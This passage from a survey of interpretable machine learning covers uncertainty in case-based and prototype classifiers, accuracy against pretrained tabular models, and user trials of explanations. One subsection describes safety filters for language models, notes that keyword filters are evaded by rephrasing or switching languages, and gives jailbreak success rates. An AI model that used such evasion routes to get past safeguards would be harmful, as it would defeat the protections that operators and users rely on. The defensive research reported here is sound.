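Font and colleagues conclude that their measures improve error detection on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 the gain is small but consistent, though the network was only 61 per cent accurate, so the gain may not carry over to networks accurate enough for practical use. On MNIST, softmax alone detected errors clearly better by the precision-recall measure, which the researchers recommend when errors are rare. But the network misclassified only 1.6 per cent of MNIST images, so the 2,000 images in this test contained about 32 errors, too few to establish which method is better.

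The retrieved images are perhaps more useful than the scores. If the neighbours of a misclassified input are mislabelled, the developer can correct the training data. If they have the right labels but look nothing like the input, the problem is in what the network learned.

Gharoun and colleagues use retrieved cases to decide whether to accept a label or send the input to a person. They run the network many times on each image, switching off different neurons at random. A class's "belief" is the 10th percentile of its probability over these runs, which is a low estimate, and 1 minus the sum of the beliefs counts as ignorance. They do the same for the three most similar images in a separate "evidence set" and combine the results by Dempster's rule, which multiplies the beliefs and discards contradictory combinations. Suppose each retrieved image gives a belief of 0.6 in "fox", 0.1 in "lion"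 and 0.3 ignorance. The combined belief in "fox" is 0.82 after two images and 0.92 after three.

The program accepts a label only if the image and its neighbours support the same class and both beliefs reach a threshold. The table compares this method with a simpler rule, which accepts a label if the entropy of the network's class probabilities is low enough. The networks BiT and ViT supply the features. The table includes CIFAR-100 results for its 100 classes and for the 20 broader groups that contain them. The test used 9,000 images, and each cell shows how many accepted labels were right, then how many were wrong.

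| Dataset and network | Retrieved evidence | Entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BiT | 6,606, 104 | 6,555, 121 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 7,709, 38 | 7,635, 44 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 groups, BiT | 5,269, 383 | 5,068, 397 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 groups, ViT | 5,521, 162 | 5,334, 193 |
| CIFAR-100, BiT | 3,351, 182 | 4,171, 599 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 4,573, 122 | 4,059, 147 |

Retrieval did better in five of the six comparisons, though often by little. In the other (CIFAR-100 with BiT), it made far fewer confident mistakes but also accepted fewer correct labels. A stricter entropy threshold accepted 3,176 right labels and 257 wrong ones there, so retrieval still did better. Human reviewers were left with 14 per cent of the images on CIFAR-10 and up to 61 per cent on CIFAR-100. Gharoun and colleagues call this workload sustainable, but few hospitals could review 61 per cent of their scans twice.

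The method is also more like a fixed threshold than its authors suggest, because the required belief is the same for every image in a dataset. More importantly, the program ignores the true labels of the retrieved images and uses only the network's beliefs about them. Dempster's rule treats these beliefs as independent evidence, but they all come from one network. If that network confuses lions with foxes, its beliefs about three retrieved images can all contain the same error, which the rule would treat as corroboration.

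### Prototypes with a spread

A prototype network compares an input with fixed vectors, so it gives a single distance to each and doesn't show whether the comparison makes sense. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) replaces these vectors with probability distributions. Its network, Prob-PSENN, learns a bell-shaped distribution of possible prototypes for each class. To label an image, it draws a prototype from each distribution, measures the distances, and gives higher probability to the classes with closer prototypes. It repeats this many times and averages the results. A decoder turns the prototypes into pictures, so the user can see several typical 4s instead of one.

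Each class now has a range of distances from the image. If the ranges for 4 and 9 overlap heavily, the image resembles both, and the network can show the closest prototypes of each to explain why. If even the closest class is far away, none of the prototypes is a good explanation. The network measures this second problem, doubt about the explanation itself, as

U = share of that class's training images that are at least as close to its prototypes

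A value of 0.99 means the image is farther away than 99 per cent of the training images in its apparent class. Vadillo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes and Japanese characters to a network trained on handwritten digits, and nearly all of the pictures got very high values.

The researchers then rejected images above a limit. The table shows the results, in per cent, for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (K-MNIST).

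| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | K-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 99.4 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| Rejected with a limit of 0.99 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy on the rest | 99.9 | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Rejected with a limit of 0.95 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Accuracy on the rest | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.7 |

The rejected images were difficult for other networks too. Li and colleagues' prototype network mislabelled 51 per cent of the K-MNIST images that Prob-PSENN rejected at the 0.99 limit, but only 4 per cent of the others. Using distributions instead of fixed prototypes changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

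If new images were like the training images, a limit of 0.99 should reject about 1 per cent of them. It rejected 3 to 11 per cent, most likely because the network had fitted its prototypes to the training images, so those images lie unusually close to the prototypes. Comparing distances with those from a held-out calibration set, as conformal prediction does, should correct this. Vadillo and colleagues' main results do not show whether rejecting the images with the lowest softmax scores would have worked as well. All the datasets contain small, simple pictures, and the researchers found it hard to learn the distributions in latent spaces with very many dimensions. The encoder has no distribution of its own, so the network cannot measure the uncertainty in where it places an image in the latent space.

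### Concept prototypes with conformal sets

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) uses prototypes that people can read. A neural network scores each concept in an image from 0 to 1, and each class has a prototype that lists which concepts should be present (1) or absent (0). The distance from an image to a class is the sum of the differences between the image's scores and the prototype's values. In an example with eight concepts, the image is 1.4 from its nearest class, and 0.5 of that comes from one concept that should be absent but has a score of 0.5. With medical images, this breakdown could show a doctor which finding to check.

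To turn distances into sets of classes, the program measures how far each image in a calibration set is from the prototype of its true class. It then finds the distance that covers 95 per cent of these images. For a new image, it returns every class whose prototype is within that distance. The set can be empty if the image matches no class.

Zhang and colleagues compared this classifier with a weighted sum of the same concept scores, using conformal sets for both. CUB contains the 200 bird species, Derm7pt contains skin lesions with five diagnoses, and RIVAL10 contains ten kinds of everyday objects and animals. Each cell gives the result for concept prototypes, then for the weighted sum.

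| | CUB | Derm7pt | RIVAL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a single label (%) | 76.0, 76.5 | 64.8, 66.3 | 99.0, 99.2 |
| "Set accuracy" (%) | 95.0, 92.1 | 94.4, 87.3 | 99.9, 100.0 |
| Average labels per set | 1, 1 | 3.4, 2.2 | 1, 1 |
| Empty sets (%) | 53.3, 29.5 | 0, 0 | 5.4, 5.1 |

The set accuracy of 95 per cent on birds must exclude empty sets, since more than half of the sets were empty and an empty set can't contain the right label. Over all the birds, the sets contained the right species about 44 per cent of the time (0.467 × 0.950). Empty sets count as errors under the conformal guarantee, so the method missed its 95 per cent target by about 50 points. The weighted sum reached about 65 per cent.

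The empty sets, which Zhang and colleagues present as caution when the evidence is insufficient, are more likely to come from a mismatch between the calibration and test images. The nearest prototype was right for 76 per cent of the birds, so roughly six in ten of the birds given empty sets would have been labelled correctly. The paper mentions that accuracy on the birds was much lower in testing than in training, and if the concept network had already learned from the calibration images, their distances would be too small. On skin lesions, the sets nearly met the target, but they contained an average of 3.4 of the five diagnoses, too many to help a doctor much.

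### Frequencies in rules and leaves

Rule lists and trees offer a simpler measure. If 18 of the 20 training examples in a leaf were "stop", the leaf's observed frequency is 90 per cent, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. With 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. Printing only "90 per cent" for both leaves would hide this difference.

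A frequency of zero needs an interval too. If none of the 30 pumps in a "run" leaf failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 pumps without a failure.

Learning algorithms choose leaves by their results, which violates an assumption behind these intervals. Suppose CORELS had 122 unrelated conditions, each covering 20 different people, and the outcome was as likely as not whatever the condition. There would still be about a 77 per cent chance that at least one condition had the same outcome in 16 or more of its 20 people. Developers should therefore calculate frequencies and intervals on examples they kept out of training.

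Bayesian rule lists, which Benjamin Letham, Rudin and colleagues published in 2015, build uncertainty into the model. The method starts with a preference for short lists and simple conditions, then uses the data to give every possible list a probability. It also gives a range of plausible risks for each rule instead of just a label. In a list for predicting strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, the first rule covers patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body and gives a risk of 58.9 per cent, with an interval from 53.8 to 63.8.

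Such an interval takes the rule as given, but other lists may be almost as probable and put the same patient under a different rule. Averaging over all the lists would account for this, but the result would no longer be a readable list. A developer can instead publish one model and treat disagreement among models in the Rashomon set as a warning, as with the 27 near-optimal trees for the COMPAS data. However, the share of trees that predict arrest is not the probability of arrest.

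Agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all learned from the same data. Every accurate model of the pneumonia records would probably have predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with asthma. Trees also cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. If a failed sensor reports −40 °C, the pump-control tree from the earlier section treats it as "up to 90 °C" and, at normal pressure, lets the pump run. Storing the range of training values for each leaf and flagging anything outside it would catch this failure with little extra work.

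### When the guarantees do not hold

Exchangeability is easily lost when pumps wear, hospitals buy new scanners, or a lender's applicants change during a recession. In *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*, Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025) predicted the binding energies of clusters of molecules from their nearest neighbours, and used the spread of the neighbours' values as a measure of uncertainty. On 3,471 held-out clusters of the same kinds as in training, the spread was well calibrated. For example, close to 5 per cent of the true values fell below the 5th percentile of the neighbours' values. But when the researchers left the largest clusters out of training and tested on those, the typical error rose from about 1 to 1.63 kilocalories per mole. They tested calibration only in the easier setting, so the spread may not have widened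 enough to match the larger errors.

Distance also depends on what information the encoder keeps. An encoder trained to label pumps by temperature alone would give the same vector to a still pump and a violently shaking one, so the shaking pump would appear to have close, unanimous neighbours. Gharoun and colleagues show a real failure of this kind, in which the network confidently labelled a lion "fox". All three retrieved images were foxes, at distances of about 0.63 to 0.66. A shark that the network labelled correctly had neighbours at 0.66 to 0.77, so a distance limit strict enough to reject the lion would also have rejected the shark. Seeing the retrieved foxes would help a person notice the error, but the program had already marked the label as certain.

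Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all cases. Suppose 90 per cent of pumps are new and 10 per cent are worn, and a monitor's sets contain the right label for 95 per cent of the new pumps but only 45 per cent of the worn ones. Overall, the sets contain the right label 90 per cent of the time, as guaranteed (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45), but they miss it for more than half of the worn pumps. If the pumps age until half of them are worn, the same monitor's overall figure falls to 70 per cent.

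The average can also hide the errors that matter most. If 96 per cent of readings should get "run", a monitor that always returns the set {run} meets a 95 per cent target but misses every pump that should stop. Developers can prevent this by calibrating separately for each true label, so that the program compares a possible "stop" only with past "stop" cases. They can also calibrate separately for groups of pumps or patients, if they know in advance which groups matter. Each label or group then needs enough cases of its own. With three past "stop" cases, the smallest possible p-value for "stop" is 1/4, so the monitor could never rule out "stop" at 90 per cent confidence.

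## What interpretable methods cost in accuracy, computing time and scale

Researchers who introduce a method usually compare it with its rivals themselves, and they have little reason to tune the rivals well. In its developers' tests, IGANN, an additive model that learns its curves with neural networks, could beat explainable boosting machines, especially on small datasets. But they had not let explainable boosting use pairs of features. When Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tuned both methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, explainable boosting was often more accurate. They attribute the difference between the two results to that restriction.

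Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set stricter rules for comparing methods on tabular data. They kept 51 of 1,053 datasets used in earlier research, dropping duplicates, artificial data and tasks for which a random split into training and test data would be unrealistic. They consulted the creators of many methods about how to run them. They tested most methods with the default settings and 200 random alternatives, allowing up to an hour for each. On small datasets they repeated the test 30 times so that the ranking would not depend on one lucky split.

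### Why a restriction can raise or lower accuracy

Even a fair comparison can go either way. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a limit on which models a learning algorithm may choose. They split the chosen model's error on new data into two parts:

error = (lowest error of any allowed model) + (how far the chosen model falls short of it)

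The first part is the approximation error. Restricting the set of models can never reduce it. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the algorithm is trained on only a sample. A restriction often reduces this error, since a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the sample by chance. The table shows the effect with invented error rates, in per cent.

| Training examples | Any model allowed | Only short rule lists allowed |
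|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 + 7 = 17 | 12 + 2 = 14 |
| 2,000 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| 200,000 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 12 + 0 = 12 |

Restricting the model to a short rule list improves accuracy with 200 examples, makes no difference with 2,000, and lowers accuracy by two points with 200,000. If some short rule list were as accurate as any other model, as Semenova and colleagues expect when the Rashomon set is large, the restriction would not lower accuracy however much data there was.

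Learning theory puts a ceiling on the estimation error. For m training examples, it is at most a constant times

√( (V + log(1/δ)) / m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here V is the largest number of inputs that the allowed models can label in every possible way. Once V is small compared with m, four times as much data roughly halves the ceiling. The actual error may be far below it.

The analysis assumes that the algorithm finds the allowed model with the fewest training mistakes, which can be hard. Suppose a lender's rule approves anyone who meets all the conditions in list A, all those in list B, or all those in list C. Even if a perfect rule of this kind exists, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find it quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any could.

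The same rule can also be written as many statements such as "a or b or c", all of which must be true. Each statement takes one condition from each list. This form is easy to learn because an algorithm can start with every possible statement and cross out any that an approved applicant fails. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are (2 · 20)³ = 64,000 statements to start with. Learning this form takes more training data than the short form would, and the resulting rule may be much too long to read. Dziugaite and colleagues use this example to show that requiring a readable form can make an easy problem intractable, even when the readable form would be just as accurate.

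### Interpretable methods compared with one another

Billa and colleagues tested twelve interpretable methods on 216 real-world tabular datasets. They count these as sixteen methods, because four can both classify and predict numbers. The task was to predict a number (regression) in 137 datasets and to choose between two classes in the other 79. Each method had one processor core, at most 50 rounds of tuning and 300 seconds for its final training.

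Regression produced a clear ranking, with explainable boosting first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN, and a weighted sum that includes squares and products of features. Decision trees, nearest neighbours and plain weighted sums came last. In direct comparisons, the difference in accuracy between explainable boosting and symbolic regression was not statistically significant.

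On classification tasks, explainable boosting had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly. The results for logistic regression, nearest neighbours, IGANN and both kinds of decision tree overlapped too much to rank them reliably. The researchers also tried to use properties of the dataset, such as its size and how far the classes overlap, to predict which method would perform best. This worked for regression but hardly at all for classification, so a developer who needs an interpretable classifier should try several.

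The study compared ordinary greedy trees with GOSDT's optimal trees. The optimal trees were much smaller and about as accurate, though the greedy trees scored slightly higher. This is surprising, because Babbar and colleagues cite an average advantage of 1 to 2 points for optimal trees. The greedy trees possibly did better because the study scored trees by F1, which GOSDT does not optimise.

GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train as a greedy tree, and IGANN took longer still. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". The extra training time is acceptable in most high-stakes settings, since a hospital that uses a tree for years can wait a few minutes for a smaller one. It matters more to a developer who has to retrain every hour, or who wants to train hundreds of trees to see how stable they are.

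The study concludes that modern interpretable methods can be competitive in accuracy, but it compares them only with each other, so it cannot show what a developer gives up by avoiding opaque models.

### Interpretable methods against pretrained models

The strongest opaque models for tables are now neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, most of them artificial. They use in-context learning: the user gives the network the whole labelled training table and a new row, and the network returns a label for that row in one pass, without adjusting its weights. The first TabArena leaderboard, in 2025, included three such models, and they did best on small datasets.

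Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboards of October 2026, which rank 99 entries, in a report on their own pretrained model. The main measure is Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. Methods gain points by beating others on individual datasets, and a lead of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. For a lead of D points, the expected share of wins is

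1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much. The leaderboards therefore also give "improvability", the share of a method's error that would be removed by switching to the best method for each dataset. For two-class tasks, the error is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. The table shows both measures. All methods except the first two are tuned, and TabArena combines several settings of each.

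| Method | Classification: Elo | Classification: removable error (%) | Regression: Elo | Regression: removable error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (pretrained) | 1,929 | 4.1 | 2,269 | 1.0 |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,920 | 5.7 | 2,395 | 0.7 |
| LightGBM (many trees) | 1,416 | 19.3 | 1,515 | 10.6 |
| Explainable boosting | 1,302 | 22.1 | 1,150 | 16.4 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32.1 | 435 | 38.7 |
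| Nearest neighbours | 1,024 | 31.7 | 873 | 22.7 |

In classification, LightGBM should beat explainable boosting on about 66 per cent of datasets, and LimiX-2 on about 97 per cent. On a two-class dataset where every method has its average share of removable error, an area under the ROC curve of 0.900 for explainable boosting would correspond to about 0.903 for LightGBM, 0.919 for LimiX-2 and 0.885 for the linear model.

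The comparison with LightGBM is therefore still fairly consistent with Rudin's claim that an equally accurate interpretable model often exists for structured data. When all three use default settings, explainable boosting scores slightly higher in classification than LightGBM and XGBoost, although the margins of error overlap. But on average the claim no longer holds against the best opaque models. In regression, explainable boosting is also well behind LightGBM, although it came first in the study by Billa and colleagues.

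Pretraining may have removed an advantage that simple models used to have on small tables. In the earlier invented example, short rule lists did better with 200 examples because a larger set of models contains more that fit the data by chance. A pretrained network has already learned from other tables which patterns are likely, so it can be complex without fitting noise as easily.

Explainable boosting may have come close to the leader on some of the 38 classification datasets, but the averages don't show how many, so a lender or hospital would have to run the comparison on its own data. The leaderboard also keeps the data fixed, so it doesn't measure gains like those Rudin's team made by finding errors in electrical grid data.

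In other ways the table overstates how well the interpretable methods perform. TabArena normally trains eight copies of a model on different parts of the data and averages their predictions. Averaging the probabilities of eight additive classifiers does not produce a plain sum of curves, so a developer who publishes a single set of charts might get slightly lower accuracy. The leaderboard also has no rule lists, sparse trees or point scores, which are the easiest models to check by hand.

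Random splits may favour complex models as well, because the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets, some with test rows from later dates or from groups absent from training. Pretrained models still lead. In classification, the removable error is 9.7 per cent for Kumo-Tabular, 21.6 per cent for LightGBM and 31.0 per cent for a linear model. The comparison does not include explainable boosting.

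Interpretable methods need computing time at different stages. Cheng and colleagues used roughly 2,700 to 3,500 graphics processor hours to pretrain their model, which is fairly small, with about 29 million weights. Users don't have to repeat the pretraining, but each prediction needs the training table as well as the network, and part of the computation grows with the square of the number of rows. A trained additive model with 30 features only has to look up 30 values and add them.

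An auditor who wants to reproduce a pretrained model's decision also needs the exact training table supplied with the input. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled rows in that table can silently degrade predictions.

### Giving a pretrained model a readable last step

Pretrained models may already work somewhat like case-based classifiers. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Biloš and colleagues, which found that models with different designs all end with a simple comparison of similar rows. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make that comparison explicit. Their KernelICL takes TabICL, an existing pretrained model, and replaces its final layers with a weighted average of the training labels:

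prediction = Σ wᵢ · yᵢ, where wᵢ = K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the label of training row i, either 0 or 1, and K is a measure of similarity called a kernel. One choice is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two rows in latent space and γ sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. Another gives equal weight to the k nearest rows and none to the rest.

Suppose γ is 1 and there are three past loans, at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from a new applicant. The first and third defaulted. Their similarities are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, which give weights of 0.67, 0.32 and 0.02. The predicted risk of default is the sum of the first and third weights, about 0.68.

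Miftachov and colleagues use the perplexity of the weights, the exponential of their entropy, to measure how many rows a person would have to inspect. If 1,000 rows had equal weight, the perplexity would be 1,000. For the three loans it is about 2, because the third has very little weight. A developer can narrow the kernel so that fewer rows matter, but this may reduce accuracy.

An ordinary in-context model processes training rows and new rows differently, so two identical applicants could end up at different points in latent space, and the distances between rows would not make sense. KernelICL therefore also sends the training rows through the last stage a second time, as if they were new. This gives identical rows identical vectors but takes some extra computation.

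According to Miftachov and colleagues, KernelICL performs on par with existing pretrained models on 55 datasets. Those models have since fallen behind. TabICL has 1,405 points on the October leaderboard for classification, about as many as LightGBM and over 500 fewer than LimiX-2. ModernNCA averages training labels, as KernelICL does, but trains a new network for each dataset. It has 1,349 points, more than explainable boosting, so a weighted average of cases can be reasonably accurate when a network learns the distances.

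The network that places rows in latent space remains opaque, and in KernelICL it also uses the training labels. It could in principle predict that an applicant will probably default and then place her among past defaulters, so that the average only repeats the network's prediction. Deleting a past loan removes its term from the sum and can also shift the other rows, because every row's position depends on the whole training table. In ordinary nearest neighbours with fixed feature weights, an auditor can delete a case and recompute the vote by hand.

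GAMformer, which Miftachov and colleagues also describe, seems more promising for audits. It is a pretrained network that reads a training table and produces the curves of an additive model. The network is opaque, but the user can check the curves and compute predictions from them without it. GAMformer's accuracy is still limited to what an additive model can achieve.

### Images

Image classifiers with a readable last step usually lose a few points of accuracy, and sometimes none. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet and the best concept bottleneck model lost at most 3.5 points. Stronger guarantees lower accuracy more, and PixPNet lost 6.5 points under the strictest limit on how much of the image could affect each vector.

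Comparing images with prototypes adds little computation. ProtoPNet compares 2,000 prototypes with 49 positions in each image, which takes about 12.5 million multiplications if each vector has 128 numbers. A standard encoder such as ResNet-50 needs around four billion.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers depend more on the encoder than other classifiers do. In Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's tests on images of the digestive tract, they scored 0.03 to 0.04 below a linear classifier with GastroNet features, but 0.07 to 0.14 below it with features learned from everyday photographs. This is probably because a linear classifier can learn to ignore features that don't matter for the task, while plain nearest neighbours use every feature to measure distance. A hospital that wants to classify by past cases therefore needs an encoder suited to its images, and that encoder remains opaque.

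### Limits of scale

The time needed to search for an optimal tree limits how far the method scales, and SPLIT can shorten the search only by giving up the proof that the tree is optimal. Once the tree is built, the size of the training data doesn't affect how long a prediction takes.

Case bases need no search for a model, but they must keep their data. A million cases with 512 numbers each take about 2 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold, while a hundred million take about 200. A bank that kept a full copy for every month, so that auditors could reconstruct old decisions, would need twelve times as much each year, though storing only the changes would reduce this. Pretrained tabular models face a similar limit, because the training table has to fit into the network's input. Miftachov and colleagues give limits of 1,000 rows for the first TabPFN, 50,000 for TabPFN-2.5 and 500,000 for TabICL.

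Long free text is harder for all the interpretable methods because it has no columns to use in a rule or a curve. A developer can count words, but capturing phrases such as "not great" requires counting word pairs too, which soon makes the list of features very large. A language model can instead extract facts from the text or turn it into a vector, but the rules or cases then depend on an opaque step, as they do with images.

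### Filters for language models

Companies that run language models face this problem when they try to block dangerous requests. A list of forbidden words is fast and anyone can check it, but users can get round it by rephrasing or switching languages. It also blocks harmless questions that contain the same words.

Some researchers have therefore combined neural networks with rules or stored cases. R²-Guard, which Mintong Kang and Bo Li introduced in 2024, has the same structure as a concept-based classifier. Neural networks estimate the probability that a message belongs to each of several unsafe categories, and logical rules relate the categories to one another and to an overall verdict. Retrieval-Augmented Defense, a 2025 method by Yang and colleagues, stores examples of known attacks and retrieves those that resemble a new request. Developers can add a newly discovered attack without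 retraining. A language model uses the retrieved examples to make the final judgement, so they influence the label but don't determine it.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, also start with rules in plain English, which set out what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses these rules to write training examples, and neural networks learn from the examples to filter conversations. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards, the filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They required 23.7 per cent more computation and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 more refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests. Users could read the rules, but nobody could tell from them which one, if any, had caused a refusal.

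## Whether people decide better with these explanations

In Koh and colleagues' tests, a program supplied the corrections that experts would make in practice. Real doctors, judges and engineers are often in a hurry and may accept an explanation without checking it. The AI Act's oversight rules cover this risk, but only experiments can show whether explanations reduce it.

These experiments measure four outcomes. Some measure whether people like an explanation or find it convincing. Others test understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's label. A few measure how accurately people decide with the model's help, or how often they catch its errors. Only accuracy and error-catching bear directly on safety, because people can like and understand an explanation and still make the wrong decision.

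People can become more accurate with a model's help without catching any of its errors. Suppose a doctor alone would get 80 of 100 scans right, and a model gets 90 right. If she always follows the model, her score rises to 90, but she repeats all ten of its errors. If explanations then help her catch five of those errors but also lead her to reject five correct labels, her score is still 90. A good trial therefore compares doctors who see the model's label and the explanation with doctors who see only the label, and reports results separately for the scans the model got wrong.

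### Trials of retrieved cases

According to a survey by Gates and Leake, *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, the first study of past cases as explanations was Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey's *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (2003). In it, 37 people rated how convincing they found predictions about whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. Cases scored significantly better than rules. But the study measured only persuasion, so a case that made a wrong prediction convincing would also have scored well.

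Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, studied a tool that recommends whether to admit a child with bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the airways, to hospital. With each recommendation, the tool shows a past patient, a short text comparing the two children and an estimate of its confidence. Doyle and Cunningham conclude that such explanations make the tool more useful to practitioners. In a related comparison, experts preferred to see a past patient close to the boundary between admission and discharge rather than the most similar one. People did not share this preference when the task concerned blood alcohol.

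Gates and Leake report that 106 experts took part in one of the bronchiolitis studies and 14 in another, but the 106 may have been patients. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of the same tool in which 12 clinicians and two specialists assessed the records of 109 patients.

Walsh and colleagues withheld the tool's output until each clinician's next shift so that it could not influence treatment. This protected the patients, but it means the study cannot show whether the tool improved any decision. The clinicians and specialists rated the output afterwards, and the researchers measured their agreement by kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.49 and 0.56 for the recommendation. For the usefulness of the past case, it was 0.36 between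 the clinicians and one specialist, and about zero between the two specialists.

A sample of the tool's output suggests why they disagreed. The new patient was 1.2 months old and was breathing no better after treatment. In support of admission, the tool cited an infant of 1.8 months who had improved after treatment and was still admitted. Age and response to treatment therefore made the case for admitting the new patient stronger (an a fortiori argument). But before treatment the older infant had moderate retractions (skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath) and the new patient had none. The older infant was sicker in this respect, so two doctors could easily differ on whether the comparison helps.

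In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson returned to the alcohol data with 89 participants, most with a background in science or engineering. Each participant saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, without being told which. They rated how good the explanations were, how convincing they were, and how far they would trust the system in future. Showing the nearest case from the other class as well as the most similar case lowered all three ratings, after controlling for wrong predictions and for how similar the cases were.

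Developers should keep the opposing case despite these ratings, because it is the part of the explanation most likely to make people doubt a wrong label. Gates and colleagues note that in Doyle's earlier work, opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

Supporting cases can also make errors look better. Eoin Kenny, Keane and colleagues (2021) showed people a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, with or without similar training images. The main effect of the images was that people judged the network's mistakes less harshly. That effect would be harmful in a twin system like Bayrak and Bach's, which found a supporting case for most of the network's wrong labels.

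Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) measured behaviour as well as opinions. Participants made simulated decisions about managing diabetes, with advice from a system that explained it with rules, with examples or not at all. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both rules and examples made people more likely to follow its advice, even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions.

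### Trials of prototype networks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two kinds of heat map with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four possible predictions for one image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. In one of the tests, they picked correctly only 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

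The participants still wanted explanations and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. Over 1,000 decisions, that preference could mean accepting 62 to 109 extra errors to keep explanations that did little to reveal errors.

Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that people had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it makes the task less like medical practice, where a radiologist would use both the explanation and their own knowledge. But the researchers also simplified the explanations. ProtoTree can take ten steps to reach a label, and participants had to work through only the last two.

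Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that *HIVE* used vague rating scales, hid the similarity scores and drew misleading rectangles around the matched regions. They traced the regions more closely and gave people simpler questions. They asked whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the object and whether it looked like the part of the new image that the network matched to it. They also asked people to predict the network's label from the ten strongest matches. The table gives the percentage of prototypes and matches that people accepted, and of labels they predicted correctly.

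| Network | Prototype relevant | Match looks alike | Label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 66 | 40 | 96 |
| TesNet | 95 | 43 | 93 |
| ProtoTree | 90 | 35 | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61 | 32 | 49 |

Most of the matches did not look alike to people, even for the best network. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that similarity in latent space need not be visible, but here no one had tampered with the images.

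The high scores for predicting labels are less encouraging than they look, because participants could often find the label without looking at the pictures. Each ProtoPNet prototype was shown with a class number and a relative confidence, so they could choose the number that came up most. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest matches were enough to reproduce the network's label. For ProtoPool on the bird photographs, ten matches were enough for only 12 per cent of decisions.

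The most favourable result comes from medicine. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype network that recognises seizures and similar patterns in EEGs. With 2HELPS2B, a specialist does this step. In the version that *NEJM AI* published in 2024, eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings into six categories, once without the network and once with it. Their average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent, and all eight improved.

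This is a large gain on a realistic task, but the explanations may have contributed little to it. The trial compared the network's help with no help, and nobody saw the network's labels without the matching cases. If the network was right much more often than 47 per cent of the time, which seems likely, participants could have gained a lot by copying its labels. An opaque network with similar accuracy might have helped them just as much. The average also does not show how participants did when the network was wrong.

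### Readable models and over-reliance

Rule lists and additive models might help people more, because people can see the whole computation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. All the versions made essentially the same predictions, so any difference in people's decisions came from what they saw.

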